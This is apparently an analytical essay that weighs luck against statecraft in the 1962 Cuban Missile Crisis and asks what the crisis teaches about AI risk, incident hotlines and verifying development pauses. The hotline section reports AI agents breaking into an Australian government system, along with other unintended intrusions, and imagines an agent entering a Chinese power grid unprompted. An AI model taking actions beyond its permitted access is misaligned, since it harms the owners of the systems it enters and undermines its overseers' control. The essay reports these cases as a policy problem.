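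McNamara's misjudgments explain how the two sides got into danger, but showing that luck got them out requires chance details, such as Arkhipov's presence aboard B-59. Ord calls that "the purest luck" and warns that "we cannot rely on luck forever" while our power to destroy keeps growing. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort*, a study of close calls since 1945, credits several escapes to individuals who often disobeyed protocol or political guidance. Whether that counts as luck is debatable. Armed forces choose and train officers for their judgement, so the system deserves some credit for a sensible refusal, but it is harder to credit the system with having that officer in the right place.

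### The case for statecraft

According to the Harvard Gazette (2007), historians disagree about whether luck or Kennedy's skill ended the crisis, and Kennedy's former aide Sorensen firmly believed it was skill. Michael Dobbs gives the Soviets some of the credit. He said in Connecticut Public's *On The Brink* (2008) that by the end Kennedy and Khrushchev were "pretty much on the same side", because both were looking for a way out.

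Radchenko makes a similar case in Engelsberg Ideas. He finds no sign in the Soviet record that Moscow meant to authorise a nuclear strike from Cuba, and Khrushchev was horrified when Castro hinted at one. Khrushchev had lost a son in the Second World War. Kennedy had served in it, and not long before the crisis he had read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of the miscalculations that led to the First World War. If both men were this anxious to avoid a war, an accident might not have led them into one. The one real test of this came when Soviet officers shot down Anderson's U-2 and Kennedy put off the retaliation that his own policy called for.

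That test was fairly mild. Kennedy could wait after the death of one pilot, but waiting would have been much harder if a nuclear torpedo had destroyed American ships. His caution also could not protect him from dangers he did not know about, such as the tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba. A careful president could have approved an invasion, believing it would stay conventional.

Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, reviews 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents, and concludes that the people in charge of nuclear weapons were, with rare exceptions, prudent, and that luck does not explain the absence of nuclear war. The review is a useful corrective to lists of close calls that treat every false alarm as a near-catastrophe. It is less helpful for Cuba, which even sceptics tend to treat as the serious case. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, uses the long record of non-use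 to argue against nuclear alarmism, but describes the missile crisis as arguably the last real threat of thermonuclear war.

Sorensen and McNamara also disagree less than they seem to. Skill can lower a risk without removing it, and Sorensen himself is the source for the most alarming estimate attributed to Kennedy.

### What the estimates measure

That estimate put the odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even". In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022), the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman compares it with much lower estimates from other members of Kennedy's team. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said 1 in 100. Douglas Dillon, another member of the ExComm, said "we didn't think there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange". Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning, thought the risk was far above 1 in 100. In a passage quoted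 in *Ellsberg on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he also put the risk at the height of the crisis above the 1 in 10 suggested by the Pentagon official Paul Nitze.

Ord's figures are about the future, and most are for the loss of humanity's potential rather than for nuclear war itself. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at 5%, and the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential at 2%. Multiplying these gives 1 in 1,000. He repeated that figure in a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, along with 1 in 10 for AI whose goals conflict with ours.

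| Who | Estimate | Of what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kennedy, quoted by Sorensen | Between 1 in 3 and even | War with the Soviet Union during the crisis |
| Bundy | 1 in 100 | War with the Soviet Union during the crisis |
| Dillon | No "real risk" | A nuclear exchange during the crisis |
| Ellsberg | More than 1 in 10 | All-out war, at the height of the crisis |
| Hellman | More than 1 in 10 | Full-scale nuclear war from a crisis like that of 1962 |
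| Hellman | About 1% a year | A major nuclear war, in normal times before 2022 |
| Ord | 5% | Full-scale nuclear war in the next century |
| Ord | 1 in 1,000 | Existential catastrophe from nuclear war in the next century |
| Ord | 1 in 10 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next century |

The Harvard Gazette attributes Kennedy's range, between one in three and even, to historians judging in hindsight. They may have reached it independently, but it looks more like Kennedy's own remark, misattributed.

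Hellman warns that the participants may have had reasons to exaggerate or play down the danger, and that they did not know about the nuclear torpedoes or the tactical weapons in Cuba. Their ignorance of these weapons is a reason to raise Bundy's figure. They also could not see how badly Khrushchev wanted a way out, so there is reason to lower Kennedy's.

None of the participants was estimating the chance of extinction. If B-59 had fired its torpedo, the nuclear detonation at sea might or might not have led to a full-scale nuclear war. The Harvard Gazette puts the likely deaths in a war at 100 million, or about 3% of the people then alive. Ord thinks a full-scale war would be very unlikely to kill everyone. The main way it could do so is through nuclear winter, in which soot in the upper atmosphere darkens and cools the Earth, but he notes that the researchers who now study it do not expect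 it to cause extinction. He finds it hard to see why New Zealand, for example, would collapse. He worries more about the possibility of larger arsenals and of effects that nobody has thought of, since nuclear weapons had existed for 38 years before anyone suggested nuclear winter.

Ord puts the total existential risk this century at one in six. Lacey, in *NTI Seminar*, reports this as the chance of human extinction, but extinction is only part of what Ord means by existential risk. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Ord asks readers to take his numbers only as the right order of magnitude.

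### What 81 years without a nuclear war can tell us

Radchenko objects that nobody can put a number on something that did not happen. One peaceful outcome cannot confirm or refute any of the figures for 1962, but a longer record helps a little. For example, if the yearly risk of nuclear war, *p*, has been constant since 1945, the chance of getting through all 81 years without one is (1 − *p*)^81.

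| Yearly risk (illustrative) | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |

Someone who started out thinking annual risks of nuclear war of 0.1% and 1% equally likely should now favour 0.1%, but only by about two to one. So 81 years of evidence do little to settle which rate is right, even though the lower one would mean about a 10% chance of nuclear war over the next century and the higher one about 63%.

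The risk of war was not constant. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman thinks the worst month of the missile crisis probably contained more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. He compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means war. Every toss so far has come up tails, but in 1962 the coin teetered on its edge first, and someone who records only the tails ignores that information.

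His example from engineering is the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal accidents until July 2000, when a tyre hit debris and burst, rupturing a fuel tank. The fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed. Concorde's tyres had already been failing at 10 to 100 times the rate of those on ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a tank. An analyst could have seen the danger from the burst tyres and punctured tanks without waiting for a fire or a crash.

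We can treat an incident from 1962 the same way, as four steps: a captain orders the use of a nuclear torpedo, the crew fires it, the United States answers with nuclear weapons, and the exchange grows into full-scale war. If each step has a one-half chance of happening given the one before, the chance of full-scale war is 1 in 16, or about 6%. I chose one-half only to make the arithmetic easy, and the result is very sensitive to that choice. A 70% chance at each step gives 24%, and a 30% chance gives less than 1%. So people can agree about most of the facts and still reach estimates as different as Kennedy's and Bundy's.

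Actual estimates for the steps are not much firmer. Hellman suggests that it would not be unreasonable to put the chance of B-59 firing its torpedo at around 25%, because one of the two officers involved wanted to fire it. But counting officers does not give a probability, and several witnesses remembered Savitsky changing his mind.

Those who argue from luck can point out that there was more than one such chain. Five independent chains with a 6% chance each would give a 28% chance of at least one war. But the incidents of 1962 were independent only at the start. A lost U-2 and a wrongly wired klaxon were unrelated, but either would have led to war only through decisions by Kennedy and Khrushchev. If the two leaders would have stopped after a torpedo, they would probably have stopped after an air-to-air missile too, and the same may well be true of losing control. The dispute over whether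 luck or statecraft prevented war is largely about these last steps, and there is little evidence about them because nobody reached them in 1962.

Hellman's yearly figure of 1% has a similar weakness. He convincingly rejects 10% a year because it would have meant about six nuclear wars in 60 years, with only a 1 in 400 chance of none. He rejects 0.1% because a crisis like Cuba about every 60 years would mean 10 to 20 of them in a thousand years, and he doubts humanity would survive so many. But if each crisis carries the 10% risk he gives as a minimum, such crises add only about 0.17% a year, which is closer to the 0.1% he rejects than to the 1% he accepts. The rest of the 1% would have to come from lesser incidents or from crises much more dangerous than his minimum. Ord's 5% per century is about 0.05% a year, roughly a twentieth of Hellman's rate, although both men take the near-misses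 seriously.

### The selection effect

Selection effects are another reason to be careful about taking comfort from survival. Only those who survive an event can look back on it, which biases what they observe. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, then everyone who studies the question will find that no such war has happened, however dangerous the period was. On that reasoning, survival is little or no evidence of how large the risk was.

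The effect is much weaker for the war that people feared in 1962, because it would have left many survivors, for example in New Zealand. Since people would have been around to observe either outcome, the peace we observe is evidence against a very high risk, and the calculation for 81 years needs little correction.

Ord says that his book makes no active use of this subject because the theory is so confusing. He does describe one way around the problem, even for extinction. People can observe how long their species has lasted, and if the risk per century were very high, almost everyone asking the question would be living early in their species' history. He adds that the argument depends on which observers one counts, which is disputed.

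A different bias exaggerates the danger. Radchenko writes that the public wants drama and historians have an incentive to supply it, so a frightening story about Okinawa spreads further than a record of officers following procedure. The popular list of near-misses is therefore a biased sample of what happened.

### What the nuclear analogy is good for

Whether any of this applies to AI depends partly on how similar AI is to nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them into four areas: early control of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation.

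Hatz reports several objections to the analogy. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. AI is largely software, which would be harder for inspectors to detect and monitor than uranium. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear weapons from early on. AI also changes faster than institutions can respond, and people don't agree about its dangers as they did about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. These objections most weaken proposals that copy a nuclear institution, such as an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

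She argues that the analogy can be useful even without a close resemblance. One use is as a source of concepts to adapt. In one proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which is modeled on nuclear deterrence, rivals hesitate to race for dominance because they can sabotage each other's AI infrastructure. Another use is as a source of warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put nuclear technology under international control, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. An AI agreement that locks in one country's lead could fail for the same reason. Finally, ambitious proposals for AI are easier to raise because governments once seriously discussed the Baruch Plan.

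This defence is reasonable but limited. Hatz included only works that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear case, so it is unsurprising that they found some. A borrowed concept can also mislead if the author overlooks a difference that matters. And the review's cases come mostly from the 1940s and from later treaties and agencies, not from the missile crisis, so the luck argument needs to be checked separately.

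### Which parts of the luck argument apply to AI

A few quiet years are weak evidence of safety for any technology that could cause a rare disaster, and near-misses provide information that a record without disasters does not. This reasoning doesn't require AI to resemble nuclear weapons, just as Concorde could serve as an example for nuclear war without resembling it. One of the works in Hatz's review recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events count as reportable incidents. The experience of 1962 supports this, since McNamara did not learn about the tactical warheads until 30 years later. Deciding in advance would also make the list of AI near-misses depend less on which stories are dramatic.

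The calculation for 81 years applies poorly to AI because it assumes a constant risk. That assumption is rough for nuclear weapons and worse for AI, where a developer may replace a system within months and a safe year with one model is little evidence that a more capable successor will be safe. The selection effect matters more for AI than for a nuclear war in 1962 if the feared outcome is that nobody survives. It does not affect the evidence from smaller accidents, because people survive to report them.

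The case for statecraft depends heavily on AI resembling the missile crisis. Kennedy and Khrushchev both understood what nuclear war would mean, and between them they could end the crisis. Decisions about AI are made by many companies and governments, which disagree about how serious the danger is. But the alarming part of the comparison also depends on the two situations being similar. A nuclear torpedo was dangerous largely because the other side had weapons ready to fire back. When an AI system fails, there may be no enemy to retaliate, and its developer may be able to shut it down.

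The comparison with Cuba fits best when AI becomes one step in a crisis between nuclear powers, as in the September 2026 incident over a Chinese ship. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that the great powers kept Cold War proxy wars from turning into direct war with each other, sometimes only barely, partly because the superpowers communicated and had hours to make decisions. AI could shorten that time and fill crisis communications with false information, though they accept that it might also help governments manage a crisis. They judge only the direction of these effects, so their work doesn't show how much higher the risk has become.

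The missile crisis provides much less evidence about existential risk from AI itself. Ord's figure for AI is a hundred times his figure for nuclear war, which is so low mainly because he expects humanity to survive even a full-scale war. Suppose Hellman is right and the chance of such a war is 63% per century instead of 5%. Multiplied by Ord's 2%, that still gives an existential risk of only about 1.3%. Accepting everything McNamara said about luck gives no reason to believe that the risk from AI is 1 in 10, because that risk depends on what advanced AI systems will be able to do and whether people can control them.

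Ord's own view of those questions has shifted somewhat. In his 2024 talk he noted that language models were not inherently agents (systems that carry out tasks through a series of their own actions), so the scenario he had focused on in his book did not directly apply. He expected people to turn them into agents, and developers have since done so. He also thought that racing between companies had increased the danger and that new interest from governments had reduced it, and it was unclear to him whether the overall risk had gone up or down.

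## Would a hotline have helped in 1962, and can one help with AI?

The missile crisis led the United States and the Soviet Union to set up a hotline in 1963, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create something similar for AI incidents. A hotline would have saved hours in October 1962. It would have helped less with the most dangerous incidents because the leaders learned of them late or not at all, a problem that is likely to be worse with AI.

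### How messages travelled in 1962

Kennedy and Khrushchev communicated mostly by letters, which their embassies encoded and sent as telegrams. Khrushchev's first offer, the letter of Friday 26 October, reached the US embassy in Moscow at about 9:40 a.m. Washington time. The State Department received it in sections, the last at about 9 p.m., more than 11 hours later. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later recalled that a Western Union messenger collected his coded cables by bicycle, and that he could only hope the man went straight to the telegraph office.

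Khrushchev avoided the delay by broadcasting. The ExComm was still working on a reply to his first letter when Radio Moscow read out the second on Saturday morning, which added a demand about Turkey. Some advisers thought at first that a news agency had made a mistake, and others suspected that hardliners had overruled Khrushchev. Soviet records opened since then suggest that he himself decided to demand more because he now thought an invasion was less likely.

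A faster link would not have removed the contradiction, since Khrushchev had changed his terms. It might have let Kennedy accept the first offer before the second one came. About 23 hours passed between the first letter's arrival at the embassy and the broadcast, and the letter spent half of that time in transit. Broadcasting the second offer also made it harder for Kennedy to accept, because America's NATO allies, Turkey above all, heard the demand for a trade too.

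Informal contacts were quicker but less reliable. On Friday a KGB officer, Aleksandr Feklisov, discussed a settlement with the ABC journalist John Scali. Washington took the terms to be Khrushchev's, but Feklisov appears to have had no instructions to offer them. So a private line between the two governments would have helped partly because each could be sure who was writing.

### The 1963 link

American and Soviet diplomats signed the hotline agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963, and the link opened on 30 August. In *Ask the Experts*, a collection of comments from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the former US intelligence official Rolf Mowatt-Larssen lists the hotline first among agreements that followed the 1962 crisis.

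The hotline was a pair of teleprinters, though people often call it the red telephone. 80,000 Hours correctly describes it as a way for the leaders to write to one another directly. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Each government wrote in its own language and encrypted its messages. Typing is slower than talking, which may have been an advantage, because it gave the translators time and spared the leaders from having to improvise. Juliette Kayyem, a former homeland security official, argues in the NTI collection that Kennedy succeeded by buying time, and a link that pressed him to answer at once would have worked against that.

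The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, first used the hotline in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when he wrote to President Lyndon Johnson after war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. McNamara, still defense secretary, later recalled that the duty officer rang him because the line ended in the Pentagon and nobody had extended it to the White House.

In June 1967 Johnson and Kosygin exchanged about 20 messages over the hotline in six days, and it made both explanations and threats easier. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and Johnson told Kosygin that the US aircraft heading towards the area were going to investigate. Maultsby's flight in 1962 had needed a similar explanation, because the Soviets might have misread it. Two days after the attack on the *Liberty*, Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop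 fighting, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria.

### What it could have changed in October 1962

Johnson could explain his aircraft because he had just sent them, but Kennedy did not know about Maultsby's U-2 flight until the plane had left Soviet airspace. With a hotline, he could have explained the flight within minutes of hearing of it, instead of apologising a day later in his reply to Khrushchev's letter. But a hotline would not have helped during the chase itself, when the danger was greatest, because the Air Force officers following it had not told the White House.

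The shooting down of Anderson's U-2 is a better case for a hotline. Khrushchev could not have volunteered that afternoon that he hadn't ordered the shot, because his defence minister reported it to him only the next morning. But Kennedy could have asked him about it, which would have made Khrushchev find out. An honest answer would have removed one reason for retaliating, but Kennedy would also have learned that Soviet officers in Cuba were firing missiles without permission, and he might have found that more frightening than a shot Khrushchev had ordered.

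No hotline could have reached B-59, which was out of radio contact. But if Savitsky had fired the nuclear torpedo, Khrushchev would have urgently needed to tell Kennedy that he had not ordered it. The message would have had to arrive in minutes rather than 11 hours, and Kennedy would have had to decide whether to believe him.

### An intrusion that no government ordered

The argument for an AI hotline starts from that last case. Suppose an AI agent run by an American company breaks into a Chinese power grid's computers on its own. Chinese officials may take this for an attack by the US government, and US officials would want to tell them quickly that it was not.

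Hotlines for AI incidents were proposed before any such incident had occurred. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that OpenAI and a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, held to find ways of keeping AI from causing conflict between states. The participants put crisis hotlines first on their list, followed by sharing information about incidents. They favoured such measures because governments can adopt them voluntarily, start small, and change them as the technology changes.

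The Channel 4 News journalist Siobhan Kennedy (2026) describes a real example in *How 2026 AI race compares to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*. She reports that OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government health system in June 2026, which she calls the first time AI agents had hacked a foreign government. OpenAI did not notice until August and did not tell the Australian government until September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese telephoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to complain. Altman explained that the agents "took actions we did not intend".

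The accounts differ on how serious the incident was. She writes that the agents nearly reached private medical records. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) gives OpenAI's version, that one model entered non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, with no evidence that it reached any individual's records. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the milder version, but a statistics service is also a less alarming target than "health system" suggests. Biddle notes that Anthropic has also disclosed break-ins by its software during testing.

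Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, asked Siobhan Kennedy what would happen if the next incident involved an American agent and a Chinese website, or the reverse. She thinks each side needs a way to convince the other that an agent acted by itself. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, finds it "really terrifying" that people could not tell a fault in a model from a deliberate act.

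Australia is an American ally, so nobody was going to mistake the breach for an act of war. But the timing weakens the argument for a hotline. For about two months the US government could not have warned anyone through OpenAI, because OpenAI didn't know about the breach. McNamara was late by less than two hours. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, its own security staff might well have found the intruder first, and the first call would have come from Beijing, asking what was going on. To answer, American officials would have had to reach the right company and have its engineers search their records while Beijing waited. Shoker and colleagues similarly note that most developers of these models are not governments, so measures between states will have to involve the companies too.

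The danger would be greatest if an agent got into military networks. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, writing for NTI, describes four years of war games about cyber threats to nuclear arsenals. The players rarely responded to a weakness in their systems by deciding to use nuclear weapons, but many put nuclear forces on alert, automated parts of the command system or gave subordinates authority in advance. Those choices would make an accident more likely, as did the alert of 1962, which put nuclear missiles on the fighters sent to meet Maultsby. A prompt and believable explanation could help a lot at that stage.

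### Would the other side believe it, or even answer?

If a government says that its AI broke into another country's network without being told to, the claim is hard to check. The government could hand over the model's instructions and a log of what it did, but it could also have edited them, and a company might refuse to release records that reveal how its best systems work. The victim can learn something from what the intruder copied or changed, but an AI agent wandering through a network may leave traces similar to those of a spy exploring it. Even if the intrusion stops right after the call, that shows only that somebody in the other country could stop it.

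A state could also blame an AI to cover for ordinary hacking. This worry seems somewhat overstated, since states already deny their hacking without that excuse. A government that calls to report an intrusion before the victim has noticed it gives up the access that a spy would want to keep, so an early warning is more credible than an excuse offered after discovery. But the Australian case suggests that early warnings may be rare.

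The other government may also refuse to talk. On 4 February 2023, just after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that Washington said was for surveillance, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China's military declined, and its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere. The equipment was available, but Beijing presumably thought that taking the call would look like accepting what the Americans had done. In 1962 both leaders badly wanted to hear from each other by the final weekend, but a channel is much less useful if one side stays silent in protest.

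### The Chinese ship

A different sort of AI failure came closer to causing a clash between the United States and China. In September 2026 CNN reported that US forces in the Middle East had prepared to board a Chinese vessel earlier that year because an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. An analyst had used an AI chatbot, which misidentified the cargo. US officials discovered the error before the boarding and called off the operation. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) summarises CNN's report, which rests on four anonymous sources. Biddle adds that the incident happened in the spring and that the analyst belonged to US Special Operations Command.

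One of CNN's sources said the false report "almost started a war". Boarding the ship would have been a serious incident, but still several steps short of a war. CNN did not say what the cargo really was or where the ship was going.

A hotline would probably not have helped find the error. Officers who think a ship is smuggling nuclear parts have a reason not to warn its government, and they would expect Beijing to deny the charge whether or not it was true. The useful check was to find out internally where the analyst's claim had come from. A hotline would have been more useful afterwards. If American sailors had boarded the ship and found ordinary goods, Washington would have needed to admit the mistake quickly, before Chinese commanders responded to what looked like a deliberate seizure.

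### The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on

A week after CNN's report, the two governments announced the results of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) listed a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "Super Intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's name for AI, and a communication channel for incidents. The dialogue would next meet by November. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the same two items. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical. The main differences are that Beijing kept the term AI and said the next exchange would take place in November, not by November. The two sides had already discussed AI at economic talks before the summit, as China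 Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) records.

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. So it is also unclear whether the channel would cover a chatbot's mistake in an intelligence report. The two militaries separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and that might fit the ship case better.

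On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the channel before the summit, said the dialogue was meant to prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents. China's public summary did not mention the testing.

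A week later, EconoTimes found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either government should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could still misread a technical event as an attack. The governments can fill these practical gaps, and the 1967 call that reached the wrong building shows why they should do so before a crisis.

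Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is less certain that the promised AI dialogue also took place, because news coverage describes the leaders' meeting but no separate session. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the two men favored different approaches to AI rules and safety. The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his remarks, which don't mention any progress on the incident channel. That agreement would not have prevented the episode with the ship, because a human analyst wrote the report and human officers prepared to act on it.

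### Checking a promise to stop

Messages ended the crisis only because each side could then check some of what the other had promised. Castro refused to let United Nations inspectors into Cuba, so Soviet crews uncovered the missiles on the decks of their departing ships for American aircraft to photograph. The Americans counted 42. Kennedy lifted the quarantine on 20 November, after Khrushchev agreed to remove the Il-28 bombers as well.

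This worked for the missiles because they were large and had to leave by sea. It did not work for the tactical nuclear warheads, which US intelligence had never detected. The last of them left Cuba in early December, so some were still on the island when Kennedy stood his forces down.

A halt in AI development would be hard to verify from overhead, as the warheads in Cuba were, unlike the missiles. Satellites can find a large data centre and may give some idea of how much power it uses, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A developer could also copy a model to another site without moving anything visible to a camera. Inspectors would need access to the computers themselves. Shoker and colleagues note that states are reluctant to accept agreements that expose their capabilities, and even less willing to limit their own development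 without a guarantee that rivals will do the same. They think safety research is easier to share because it can be kept separate from work on making models more capable. That is a reason to expect more from Bessent's exchange of testing methods than from any agreed pause.

The difference would matter most after a sudden breakthrough. If a laboratory in one country began to improve its systems very fast, the other government might fear falling permanently behind within days. The first country's leader could use the hotline to promise a pause, but the other government would have no photographs to confirm it. To make the promise believable, the first leader would have to let inspectors in at once, and the two governments would need to have agreed beforehand who would inspect and what they could see. Kennedy had more time in 1962, when more than three weeks passed between Khrushchev's promise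 and the end of the quarantine.
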